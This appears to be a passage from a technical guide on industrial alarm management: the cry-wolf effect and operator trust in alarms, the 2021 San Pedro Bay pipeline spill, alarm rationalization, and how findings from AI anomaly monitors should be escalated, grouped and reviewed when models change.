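An operator who has answered many false alarms comes to expect the next one to be false too. This is called the cry-wolf effect, and it can delay the response to a fault that the monitor has detected correctly.

### Compliance and reliance

Operators can trust a monitor in two ways. Compliance is acting when the monitor raises an alarm, such as sending a crew when it reports a burst main. Reliance is assuming all is well when the monitor is silent, and doing other work instead of checking the pressures. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, drew this distinction in the early 2000s.

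In theory, an operator's compliance with alerts should depend on the monitor's precision, and reliance on its silence should depend on how often nothing is wrong when it is silent. Suppose a monitor produces 100 alerts, 10 of them real, and misses one event in 10,000 quiet hours. Each alert has a 10% chance of being real, but nothing is wrong in 99.99% of the quiet hours. The operator could reasonably doubt the monitor's alerts and still trust its silence. More false alarms would mainly reduce compliance, while more misses would mainly reduce reliance.

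### Experiments on the cry-wolf effect

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) repeatedly interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they ignored more alarms when fewer were true. Only about 10% answered all or none of the alarms.

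Matching seems like a sensible compromise, but it leads to more mistakes. If 75% of alarms are true and an operator answers 75% of them at random, then

share of correct decisions = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

Answering every alarm would be correct 75% of the time.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants, that tested a wider range of precision, from 10% to 90%. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. While ordering chemicals, they also had to decide whether to rework a container of the product when a red light indicated that it might be faulty.

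In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. Individuals differed widely. Of the 35 participants at a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some of them, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms made sense in this game because it left more time for the other task, and the penalty for missing a fault was no larger than the penalty for a false response. In a real plant, missing a fault is usually far worse than responding to a false alarm.

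Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed how much the same 56 people trusted the alarms. Participants responded more often when they estimated the alarms' precision to be higher, and their trust ratings did not explain this link. Trust was lowest at a precision of 50%, where the alarms were hardest to predict, and higher at 10%, where people ignored most of them. Asking operators whether they trust a monitor may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will respond to its alarms.

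The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, in which 80 students could check each alarm against data that were always correct. A check took about eight seconds. Even at a precision of 10%, participants checked nearly every alarm, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. At 90% precision, only 87% were correct, because many participants complied with alarms without checking them. Checking left less time for other work, and at a precision of 50% or less, participants completed about a fifth fewer chemical orders than in the first experiment.

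Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder. When a check took about 14 seconds, 60 new participants checked only slightly less often. But when another 60 had a third task, they ignored most alarms at 10% precision, though checking remained the most common response at 30% precision.

These were simple alarms without AI, but the results are relevant to AI monitors with low precision, such as the nuclear utility's, where as few as one in five findings may have been real. Engineers with time and good data would probably still check most of those findings, but a control room operator might not during an upset.

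### When false alarms also reduce reliance

Some experiments suggest that false alarms affect reliance too. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, 2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no automated aid and a second had a perfect one. The third group's aid gave false alarms in 32 of 40 normal trials, and the fourth group's missed 32 of 40 failures.

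The students took 0.41 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm from the perfect aid and 1.69 seconds when the aid often gave false alarms. Misses did not slow them down. This is what the theory predicts for compliance. But the aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They still followed the target less accurately than the group with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge.

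Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar effect with an aid that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for a particular digit, helped by a red or green light. When the green light was right 90% of the time, participants relied on it if the red light was right 95% of the time, but showed no reliance on it if the red light was right 75% of the time. Changing the green light's accuracy had no measurable effect on how they responded to the red one.

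Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, participants trusted the green light whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, no matter how many false alarms the red light gave. When participants could check, they relied on the green light less as its accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, even though the red light had become more accurate. The green light's misses explain this drop in reliance better than the red light's false alarms do.

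The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is stronger than the evidence that they reduce reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear missing a fault more than they fear a false alarm, so any doubt about a system could make them more watchful. Watching more closely can help if the monitor does miss faults, but it takes up time the monitor was supposed to save.

### From the laboratory to the control room

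The students made hundreds of decisions in under an hour, with little at stake. A control room operator might see one real leak in a career, and a wrong response may hurt people. The lowest precision in these experiments was 10%, but a monitor for weekly or yearly events can easily do worse.

Studies of professionals at work are scarce, and the best evidence comes from air traffic control. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts, from five facilities, warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one or respond late. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

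This fits the experiments in which people could check the alarms, since air traffic controllers can follow the aircraft on radar. But about half of these alerts were true, a much higher share than in many systems. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of a West African control system and classified all but two as false. Good results when about half the alerts are true don't show that controllers would respond as well when real alerts are this rare.

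Experience and a good view of the process can protect operators from the cry-wolf effect. The operators in the San Pedro Bay oil spill had decades of experience, but the information they used to check the alarms was misleading.

### The San Pedro Bay pipeline spill

On 1 October 2021, crude oil began leaking from an underwater pipeline near Huntington Beach, California. A company called Beta Offshore used the pipeline to pump oil 17 miles from Platform Elly to a station on shore. *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces the leak to two container ships that had dragged their anchors across the pipeline almost nine months earlier.

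The leak detection system checked a volume balance against set limits, so it was not an AI monitor. It worked much like the material balance that could have helped at Texas City. At each scan, it compared the oil entering the pipe with the oil arriving on shore, adjusted for changes in pressure, temperature and the level of an onshore tank, and added the difference to a running total. A leak makes that total grow steadily, and the alarm sounded when the imbalance passed a short-term or long-term limit.

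The system also estimated where the leak was, using pressure readings from the two ends of the pipe. The estimate could be accurate to within about a mile for a leak of more than 20% of the flow, but the error was much larger for small leaks. On 1 October the display showed the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform, when it was several miles away on the seabed.

The operators already had reasons to suspect a false alarm. That afternoon a tank that separates water from oil had malfunctioned, and the water content in the pipe had risen from the usual 0.5% to about 50%. Staff fixed the tank at about 16.00, ten minutes before the first leak alarm. Throughout the day, the operators had also received alarms about lost communication between the platform and the shore.

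They responded to each leak alarm by stopping the pump, and restarted it seven times:

| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Pump restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 16.10 | 17.10 | 17.40 |
| 17.52 | 17.53 | 19.03 |
| 19.15 | 19.42 | 20.29 |
| 20.39 | 20.43 | 21.12 |
| 21.23 | 21.24 | about 21.44 |
| 22.01 | 22.33 | 23.15 |
| 23.30 | about 02.20 | 05.11 |
| 05.28 | 06.04 | not restarted |

The pump ran for a total of about seven of the 14 hours after the first alarm. The NTSB counts eight alarms because it treats each series of signals as one, while PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, counted 83 separate signals.

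Between alarms, staff looked for oil around the platform, restarted the leak detection software and tried a different flow meter. From about 00.20 to 02.20 they compared the meters at both ends by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were missing. A boat crew then searched the route in the dark with a spotlight and torches. They found nothing, and the night operator restarted the pump. After the eighth alarm, the day operator stopped the pump and asked for a search in daylight. At 08.09 the boat crew reported a sheen of oil a mile and a half long.

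The leak released about 588 barrels and caused an estimated $160 million in damage. The company's written procedure, in bold red letters, required operators to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the system indicated one. They also had to isolate it by closing valves at three locations. Stopping the pump met only part of the procedure, and the NTSB first mentions closed valves at 10.02, almost 18 hours after the first alarm.

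NTSB concluded that the water, the wrong location and the frequent communication alarms contributed to the operators' mistaken belief that the leak alarms were false, and that poor training contributed to the delay. The operators had learned on the job, with no simulator and no formal training on the leak detection system. PHMSA found that the company could not produce records of any annual emergency shutdown exercise in the previous five years, though its parent company, Amplify, was contesting PHMSA's findings in October 2023. The day operator had slept only about two hours the night before, but NTSB attributed the response to training rather than fatigue.

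### Were the operators irrational?

The operators stopped the pump within five minutes of three of the alarms and spent most of the night looking for a cause, so this was not a case of people irrationally ignoring good warnings.

They also had grounds for doubt. The night operator had seen false leak alarms before, and the day operator thought that this was another loss of communication, telling investigators that "it happens to us all the time". If someone has seen n false alarms and no real ones, a simple estimate of the chance that the next one is real is

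p = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

After 50 false alarms, a number chosen only for illustration, that chance is about 2%.

The eight alarms were also weaker evidence of a leak than they may seem, because the same measurement error could have triggered all of them. After every restart, the alarm returned within 10 to 17 minutes. A leak would explain this, but so might the water in the pipe, which could have distorted the measurements each time.

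Some of the doubt had no good basis, however. The NTSB examined the alarm data and found no correlation between communication failures and leak alarms. Finding no oil at the platform ruled out a leak there, but the operators took it to mean there was no leak anywhere. They should have given more weight to the comparison by hand. The readings at the two ends normally disagree for a few minutes after a restart, but here oil was still going missing after hours of pumping. A faulty meter on the platform was an unlikely explanation, because the alarm had come back after the night operator switched meters. Restarting the pump at 05.11 is hard to justify.

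Even a 2% chance of a leak was probably enough to justify a shutdown. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, weigh warnings by a cost rule much like the one for escalating alerts. Responding is worthwhile when the chance of a real event exceeds the cost of responding divided by the loss it prevents. If a shutdown would have cost $500,000 and prevented half of the $160 million in damage, it would have been worthwhile at any probability above about 0.6%. The cost and the share of damage avoided are guesses, but with a 2% chance of a leak, a shutdown would have been worthwhile at any cost below $1.6 million, more than three times the assumed figure.

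It seems the operators reasonably doubted the first alarms but should have kept the pipeline shut until they had ruled out a leak. Following the procedure would have kept it shut, because the procedure required a shutdown whether or not they believed the alarm.

### Showing likelihood and evidence

One remedy is to show operators how likely an alarm is to be real. A likelihood alarm does this with more than two levels, such as "normal", "possible leak" and "probable leak". *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports that earlier research had shown that three levels can reduce the problems of two-level alarms. Manzey and colleagues also report that people make better decisions with likelihood alarms when they have no other information.

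The extra level does not always help. Colcombe ran four experiments with a cockpit traffic display. Lowering the alert threshold led to more false alerts and worse performance on other tasks, and likelihood alerts did not make up for this. Even an alert marked "possible" interrupts the operator, and the levels are misleading if the probabilities behind them are wrong.

Operators can also judge an alarm by its evidence, as in the experiments where checking was possible. But the leak detection system at San Pedro Bay already displayed evidence. One of its indicators rose during the first hour, which led the operators to stop the pump. According to PHMSA, the system had also estimated a loss of about 34 barrels by 16.15. The operators had little reason to find this estimate convincing, because they already doubted the system that produced it. An independent measurement is more useful because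 it isn't open to the same doubt.

Wrong evidence in an alarm can be worse than none. The location "Mile 0" led people to search the platform, and each search made the alarm look more like a mistake. A less specific message, such as "location uncertain, check the whole line", would have been more helpful. An AI monitor that lists the sensors with the most unusual readings could cause the same problem if operators assume the fault must be near those sensors.

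### A rule for the first alarm

A company can also take the decision away from the operator. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding instructions when operators cannot check an alarm and a miss would be much worse than a false response. Their example is airline pilots, who must normally follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system whether or not they can confirm the danger.

Operators would still need to reduce false alarms under such a rule, because each one would cause a shutdown. Five false alarms a month, each causing a six-hour shutdown, would stop a pipeline for 30 hours, or about 4% of the time. Stopping and starting also changes the pressure in the pipe, and NTSB found that pressure fluctuations in normal operation had made the crack at San Pedro Bay grow. Frequent false alarms could also tempt staff to turn the system off. PHMSA found that a superintendent had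 told an operator to put the leak detection system in "sleep" mode, a maintenance setting that disables the alarms.

Beta Offshore already had a rule, and it failed partly because nobody had made sure the operators could follow it under pressure. A rule also has to cover restarting. It could require approval from someone outside the control room and a daylight inspection of the whole route. Under that requirement, the operators would have waited about three hours longer on 2 October than they did.

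The company's plea agreements over the spill require it to report every leak alarm immediately to a state warning centre. This could have helped on the first evening, when a ship's crew reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 18.30 but nobody told Beta Offshore because the source was unknown. If the centre's staff had already known about the leak alarm, someone might have connected the two. But the staff will also receive the false alarms, and they too may learn to discount the alarms.

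### Feedback on past alerts

In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants learned how reliable the alarms were by making 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after each mistake. Their estimates were usually close, although they overestimated the reliability of the least reliable alarms and underestimated that of the most reliable ones. In a control room, an alarm may clear without anyone finding out what caused it, so operators have to judge reliability from memory and guesses.

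Beta Offshore's procedures required a monthly review of false alarms. Such a review should record the cause of each alarm and how staff established it. A good record might have shown the San Pedro Bay operators that lost communication did not explain the leak alarms. But investigating every alarm takes time, and the results may make operators less likely to act on alarms, for example if they thought one in ten was real and learn that the true figure is one in a hundred.

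Feedback is therefore most useful when it leads to repairs. After the spill, Beta Offshore spent about $180,000 on its communication networks, about a thousandth of the cost of the spill's damage. It also installed a new leak detection system designed for the oil in its pipeline. Amplify says communication failures and the resulting alarms have fallen significantly.

When few real leaks have happened, feedback on past alarms can't teach operators much about them, but operators can practise with simulated leaks. The NTSB recommended this kind of training after a 2005 study, and PHMSA changed its rules in response. A company with an AI monitor could replay the recorded faults that engineers use to test the software and have operators practise the full response. This takes staff time, and the company has to label the exercises clearly so that operators don't remember them as more false alarms.

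## Deciding which AI findings deserve an operator's action

Operators can follow a firm instruction to act on an alarm only if someone has already decided what the alarm means and what to do about it. Companies decide this in a review called rationalization, where they justify each proposed alarm and record its cause, consequence, response, limit and priority. Most of an AI monitor's raw findings would fail this review, though some of them matter.

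### How a company justifies an alarm

Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019) recommends a review team of process and control engineers, preferably with two operators from different shifts, and a facilitator who has no responsibility for the part of the plant under review. The team takes one signal at a time. For the low-pressure alarm on the town's water main, its record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
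|---|---|
| Condition | Pressure at the pump outlet is too low |
| Likely cause | Stopped pump, burst main or wrongly closed valve |
| Consequence of inaction | Homes on the hill lose water |
| Operator's response | Start the standby pump; if pressure stays low, send a crew to look for a burst |
| Time available | 10 minutes |
| Limit | 3 bar |
| Priority | Medium |

If the team can't specify how the operator should respond, it should reject the alarm. Rockwell Automation, another maker of control systems, divides the review into nine steps and uses the first four to reject proposals that don't qualify as alarms. These steps check whether the alarm is valid, what happens if nobody acts, how the operator can confirm and correct the problem, and how long that takes. Emerson adds that the alarm must matter in the plant's current state and must not duplicate another one.

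Emerson doesn't count acknowledging an alarm, watching the control system deal with it or writing in a logbook as operator responses, because none of these affects the event. ISA-18.2, as CSB summarises it, suggests moving an alarm to another system if the operator's only action is to pass the information on.

The BP-Husky refinery near Toledo had no written response to a high level in the fuel gas mix drum. In practice, the control room operator radioed colleagues outside, who drained the drum by hand. According to the CSB, written instructions could have required operators to identify the liquid using the drum's two level gauges, find its source, and stop the flow before asking anyone to drain it. A team that had tried to fill in the "response" line for this alarm might have noticed that draining the drum did not stop more liquid from flowing in.

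The review can also remove alarms that a plant needs. In *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* (2020), Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the ISA-18 committee, report that a well-known contractor removed critical alarms at a company where one of the two had worked, and that reportable incidents followed. E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* advises recording the reason for every removal, so that a later engineer can at least question it.

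Rushing the review makes such mistakes more likely. Dunn and Sands outline a plan for a plant with about 4,500 alarms and allow two weeks for the main review. Ten eight-hour days leave just over a minute per alarm. A team can keep up that pace only by reviewing similar alarms as a group, and it has little time for an unusual one.

### Setting the limit and the priority

The time an operator needs determines where the limit can go. Suppose a water tank fills at 2% a minute, and an operator needs 10 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and stop the flow. Then

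highest workable limit = 100% − (2% × 10) = 80%

Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* explains that an alarm limit too far from normal operation leaves too little time to respond, while one too close produces nuisance alarms. If a tank normally fills to 75%, a limit of 80% works. But if it fills at 5% a minute, the alarm has to sound at 50% to give the operator enough time, and the tank passes that level every night.

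Sometimes engineers can slow the process down instead. The Toledo refinery's new owner limited the flow through the valve that had fed the overflow. The limit is about 10,000 barrels a day, a third of the valve's estimated capacity, which could give people roughly three times as long to respond.

Priority tells the operator which alarm to answer first. E2G starts from the worst consequence and adjusts for urgency. The chemical company Solvay based its consequences on those in its other risk assessments, covering people, the environment, equipment, quality and productivity, according to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*. A simple version for the water company might be:

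| Worst consequence | More than 30 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss of output | Low | Low | Medium |
| Damaged equipment or homes without water | Low | Medium | High |
| Injury or serious pollution | Medium | High | High |

Priorities stop helping when most alarms have the same priority, as they did at Milford Haven. If only 5% of the last 275 alarms there had been high priority, one operator could have answered the high-priority alarms in about six minutes.

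Milford Haven was an extreme case of a common problem. In a student dissertation, Hills found that one company's alarms were rated high priority five to six times as often as the standards recommend. A team that looks at each alarm on its own can easily conclude that every one is important, so it also needs to check the overall distribution of priorities and lower some of them.

Teams may also confuse priority with classification. Dunn and Sands explain that priority exists only to help the operator, while classification groups alarms by how the company must manage them. An alarm that guards against a major accident may need extra testing and training but still have medium priority if the operator has an hour to respond.

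### Why an anomaly score fails the review

In the earlier example of the pump that draws too much power for its flow, the review team can record the condition as "unusual power for this flow" and the limit as the monitor's alert threshold. It can't fill in the consequence, response or time available, because these depend on the cause, which could be anything from an open bypass valve to a failing pump. Without those entries, the team can't set a priority either.

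Raising the monitor's accuracy would not fill these gaps, because even a perfect detector of unusual readings would report only that the readings are unusual. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) point out in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that detecting an attack on a control system does not identify which sensor or actuator the attacker manipulated, so operators have difficulty finding the root cause.

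Fung and colleagues' interviews with 18 practitioners also suggest that diagnosis is the harder step. The interviewees described raising alarms, coordinating the operators' response and analysing data to improve the alarm rules. The researchers propose building AI tools for the work after detection.

Eighteen interviews can't show how common the problem is. According to a poster on the project by Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), the researchers approached engineers, vendors and consultants who deal with alarms, so the results don't come only from operators. But staff at the nuclear utility had the same complaint about their software.

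Software can try to supply the missing explanation. Attribution methods rank the sensors by how much each contributed to the score. The poster describes tests of eight such methods on more than 200 simulated attacks and an analysis of which attack properties affect their accuracy. In *AXIS*, Dutta (2025) used a language model that looks up background information to explain anomalies. A quick, readable explanation could save an operator several minutes, but a wrong one could do harm, as the wrong leak location did at San Pedro Bay. The operator therefore needs a way to check the explanation against something other than the monitor.

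### Three ways to handle an unexplained finding

Engineers can turn a recurring pattern into a named condition. For example, if a pump has drawn too much power six times, and crews found rags in the impeller each time, engineers can define a "partly blocked pump" alarm with a cause, a consequence and a response.

The Toledo refinery's new owner did something like this without AI. The fuel gas mix drum has two level gauges. One calculates the level from the liquid's pressure, assuming a mixture of amine and water, while the other uses radar and reads correctly for any liquid. Naphtha is lighter than the amine mixture, so it makes the pressure gauge read too low. A gap of more than 10% now triggers an alarm warning that the liquid is probably a hydrocarbon. If naphtha is about 30% lighter, the gap reaches 10 percentage points once the drum is a third full. The operator now learns that the drum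 may contain something flammable, whereas an anomaly detector might have reported only that the gauges disagreed.

However, this approach works only for faults that engineers have seen before or can predict. A plant's most serious fault may not recur for decades.

Companies can instead send unexplained anomalies to an engineer, as the nuclear utility does. The engineer has time to compare the readings with past cases, and a false finding doesn't interrupt the operators. But a novel fault may need action before anyone can identify it. If the engineer reads the queue once a day, a finding waits 12 hours on average, and the vessel may overflow in one hour. This is a serious objection because novel faults are a main reason to install an AI monitor. Operators may also lose track of the plant's condition. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising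 control room alarms* notes that companies struggle to reduce alarms without this happening.

The remaining option is to give the operator an advisory with a short set of checks. For the pump, the operator could compare the flow with a second meter, look at the bypass valve's position on the screen and see whether the standby pump behaves the same way. This gets the finding to someone who can act immediately, and the checks replace a diagnosis that the monitor can't provide. But checks take time, and the operator may not get to them during an upset. If no response is required, the advisory may go unanswered even on a quiet night.

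Checks can also put people in danger. At Toledo, two employees went to the drum after a request to look at its level, and it was full of naphtha. The list should therefore start with what the operator can do from the control room and warn against sending anyone to equipment whose contents are uncertain.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Operators can sometimes respond to a problem without knowing its cause. For example, if the level in a vessel is rising, the operator can cut the feed. The review team can therefore define a response to a dangerous trend even when it can't list every fault that might cause the trend.

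After the fire at Toledo, the refinery wrote a procedure of this kind for its crude oil tower. It defines several abnormal situations and specifies when to shut the tower down or put the unit into circulation, a holding mode. The tower's pressure exceeded 38 pounds per square inch 11 times during the day shift before the fire, twice before 11.00. CSB concludes that, with this procedure, staff would have stopped or circulated the unit before noon, almost seven hours before the fire. They would not have needed to work out how the day's separate problems were connected.

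An AI monitor could use the same approach. When it reports an unexplained anomaly in a hazardous part of the plant, the operator could stop any planned changes, reduce the feed or move to a known safe state. The consequences depend on the plant. Holding a batch for 20 minutes may do almost no harm, but cutting off a town's water or a hospital's electricity can hurt people. Where no safe state exists, operators have to act on a partial diagnosis, and neither an engineer's queue nor a list of checks fully solves the problem.

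### A rule for escalation

Companies can combine these considerations in one rule. It depends on the consequence, the time available, the confidence in the finding and whether a person can improve the outcome. The benefit of telling someone is roughly

benefit = p × q × L

where p is the probability that the finding is real, L is the loss if nobody acts, and q is the share of that loss the person can prevent. The cost thresholds for false alarms already take account of p and L, but they assume that the person who gets the alert can prevent the whole loss.

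Suppose an AI finding means there is a 10% chance of losing £50,000. If the operator can prevent 80% of the loss, the alert is worth £4,000. If the operator has time to prevent only 2%, it is worth £100, which may be less than the cost of distracting the operator from another alarm.

In practice, few companies could put reliable numbers on all this for every finding. They can apply the rule as a series of decisions:

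1. If inaction would cause little harm, log the finding.
2. If harm could occur before a person can prevent it, use automatic protection and inform the operator.
3. If there is time for an engineer to investigate, send it to the engineer with a deadline.
4. If the operator has to act sooner and can reduce the harm, send it to the operator.
5. If the operator can't reduce the harm, find someone who can, or change the equipment.

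Among findings that go to the operator, a likely fault should trigger an alarm. A doubtful one should too if the possible harm is great or the response is easy and safe. If the evidence is weak and the response would be disruptive, an advisory with checks is better, as long as it sets a deadline for deciding.

The company should use a cautious estimate of the time available and measure the response time on a busy day. At Toledo, seven minutes passed between the drum's high-level alarm and the radio call that began the response.

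### Four findings, four destinations

The rule sends the following findings to different places:

| Finding | Harm if nobody acts | Time available | Confidence | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bearing wear | Pump fails | Weeks | High | Engineer |
| Suspected oil pipeline leak | Growing spill | Minutes | Moderate or low | Operator alarm |
| Two level sensors disagree | Depends on what they protect | Uncertain | High that something is wrong | Operator or technician |
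| Vessel will overfill in two minutes | Fire or explosion | Two minutes | High | Automatic protection |

The monitor should send a finding of bearing wear to the engineer because an operator can do little about it. If the bearing's temperature is 15 degrees below its limit and rises by one degree a week, the engineer has about 15 weeks to plan a repair. The temperature could start rising faster, so the company should keep an ordinary high-temperature alarm for the operator. The monitor should also resend the finding with a shorter deadline if the estimated time remaining falls sharply.

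A suspected leak in an oil pipeline goes to the operator even if it is unlikely to be real, because oil escapes for as long as the pump runs and the operator can stop the pump and close the valves within minutes. In light of the San Pedro Bay spill, the alarm's record should also state who can approve a restart and what evidence they need. Closing the valves on a water main could cut off homes, so the operator might first compare the flows at both ends of the main, unless the pressure is already falling fast.

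A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not how dangerous it is. If one of them is a spare flow meter used for monthly reports, a technician can look at it next week. If both measure the level in a vessel that could overflow, the operator should treat the level as unknown, stop filling the vessel and check the level another way, such as by calculating it from what has gone in and come out. If the automatic shut-off depends on one of these sensors, the operator also needs to know that the shut-off may have failed.

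There is no time for any of this when the vessel is overfilling. An operator would have only two minutes to notice the alarm, understand it, choose the right valve and wait for it to close, perhaps during an alarm flood. Automatic protection can close the valve in seconds.

### When to leave people out

HSE's sixth recommendation after Milford Haven was that critical safety alarms should stand out from others, that operators should get no more alarms than they can effectively monitor, and that the plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator responding to a control-system alarm.

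At Toledo, CSB concluded that an interlock, an automatic response to an out-of-limit condition, could have closed the valve feeding the overflowing tower when the level got too high. The refinery may have planned one, but CSB found signs that a 2016 design review deleted it because the team had not considered that naphtha could overflow into the fuel gas system. When naphtha did overflow into that system in 2019, an operator closed the valve before the liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery added no automatic safeguard afterward. The operator's success in 2019 is weak evidence that someone could do the same on a day with 3,712 alarms.

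Some hazards develop even faster. When a furnace loses its flame, fuel can build up to a dangerous level in less than 10 seconds, according to industry guidance quoted by the CSB.

Companies can count an operator's response as a safeguard. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* requires a sensor, an alarm, a response and equipment that lets the operator carry it out. A basic arrangement can reduce risk by a factor of up to 10, for example from one vessel overfill a year to one in ten years at best. For a larger reduction, HSE treats the alarm as part of a safety system, which must meet a stricter standard. An anomaly score with no defined response would not qualify at either level.

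A false automatic shutdown loses production, disturbs other equipment and leads to a restart, which can be dangerous in itself. An AI monitor with many false alerts is therefore a poor trigger for shutdowns. For the overfilling vessel, a level switch independent of the monitor would be simpler and easier to test. The monitor could help by detecting the imbalance an hour earlier, while the operator still had time to correct it.

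An alarm just before an automatic shutdown may be useful, but Control Global notes that this is true only if the operator has a way to prevent the shutdown and enough time to do it. Even when nobody can stop a vessel from overflowing, an alarm could warn people outside to move away from it, and the team should document that as a valid response.

### What an escalation should contain

The operator needs enough information to begin responding without opening several other screens. Standards already endorse alarm response procedures, which exida describes as guidance for responding to an alarm. An escalation from an AI monitor should include:

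- what the monitor measured and what it expected
- the likely consequence and the estimated time left
- the first action, and who has the authority to take it
- checks that don't depend on the monitor
- how often similar findings have been real
- who else has received it.

For the town's water system, a useful message might read: "Main to hill district losing about 90 cubic metres an hour for 6 minutes. Possible burst. District may lose water in 20 minutes. Compare tank outflow with district meter. If they differ, call the duty crew." The operator can disagree with this message because it includes the evidence and a way to test it. An alert that reads only "Anomaly score 0.94" gives the operator no basis for deciding whether to act.

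One person should be responsible for each escalation, so that nobody assumes someone else is dealing with it. The company can assign escalations to a role, such as the operator of the east console or the engineer on call, and the software should look up who is on duty. Other people can receive a copy, but the message should make clear that they don't have to act.

### If nobody answers

Repeating an unanswered alarm does not guarantee a response. In the 75 minutes before the fire at Toledo, the most frequent alarm was for high flow into the fuel gas mix drum. This alarm was a clue to where the liquid was coming from. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 18.30, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

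Escalations need a deadline instead, based on the last moment when action can still work:

latest start = time available − time needed to act

If homes will lose water in 20 minutes and the response takes eight, someone must start within 12 minutes. The software could alert the operator immediately and contact the shift supervisor after five minutes if nobody has begun. At 12 minutes, the control system could start the standby pump automatically, if engineers have checked that this is safe. Acknowledging the alert should not stop the escalation, because the operator may have done so only to silence the tone.

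Contacting a supervisor helps only if the supervisor is free. In a large upset, the same event may fill both people's screens. At Texas City, the operator had no experienced supervisor for the last two and a half hours before the explosion. If the second person is likely to be unavailable and the harm is severe, the company should install automatic protection rather than rely on the operator's response.

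Findings can also get lost between shifts. On the afternoon of the Toledo fire, managers and engineers met to discuss the unstable crude tower and noted that staff should lower the furnace temperature. CSB understands that the night shift never received this information. An open escalation should therefore stay on a list that the outgoing operator reviews with the incoming one, who should accept responsibility for it by name.

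### Treating a model change as a plant change

When engineers retrain a model or change its threshold, they change which faults operators hear about and how soon. Refineries and chemical plants already review equipment changes through a process called management of change, and that process should also cover changes to the monitor. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes differences in alarm settings between operators to a lack of such procedures.

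Besides filling in the form, reviewers of a model change need to examine how it affects the whole response, from the first unusual reading to the operator's action. When the Toledo refinery replaced a manual valve on a bypass pipe with an automatic one in 2019, the paperwork read "the process is not changing", and reviewers found no new hazards. Naphtha later flowed through that pipe into the fuel gas mix drum.

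Changing the alert threshold can alter the operator's response even if the plant itself hasn't changed. If engineers raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, the monitor may still detect every burst main, but too late for the operator to prevent the loss of supply.

Before approving a change, the company should run the old and new versions side by side on the same recordings, including the worst days on record and known faults kept out of the training data. Reviewers can compare missed faults, detection delays and the number of alerts in the busiest ten minutes. Shi and colleagues warn that a diagnostic method for deciding when to update a detector can delay a necessary update or trigger an unneeded one, and they recommend controlled comparisons before any operational change.

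The approval record should contain the model version, the training period, the threshold, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. Engineers also need the previous version ready in case the new one performs badly. Operators should learn about the change before their shift, especially if a familiar alert will appear later than it used to or not at all.

Models that update themselves are harder to control, because nobody can review changes made every hour. A company could let such a model send findings to the engineer's queue, but use a frozen version to trigger operator alarms and replace that version only after tests. The frozen version will become outdated as the plant changes, so the company has to schedule reviews of it and bring them forward when the rate of false alerts rises.

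## Grouping, delaying and suppressing alarms

Even if a company has justified each of its alarms, a single fault can set off dozens. Engineers can reduce the load by programming the control system to delay, merge or suppress alarms. AI tools can also help, for example by matching a flood to earlier ones or summarising it in a few sentences. All these methods shorten the alarm list, but they can also hide an alarm the operator needs.

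### Deadbands and delay timers

A deadband stops an alarm from repeating while a reading hovers around its limit. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical plants with language-model agents, a high alarm with limit L and deadband h follows two rules:

- the alarm starts when the reading reaches L
- the alarm clears when the reading drops below L − h.

A tank level that swings between 78% and 82% sets off only one alarm if the limit is 80% and the deadband is 5%. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm can stay on long after the problem has passed, so the next rise won't set off a new one.

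An on-delay timer makes the alarm wait until the reading has been past its limit for a set period. An off-delay timer keeps the alarm active for a while after the reading returns to normal, so that quick repeats count as one alarm. However, a separate fault during the off-delay makes no new sound.

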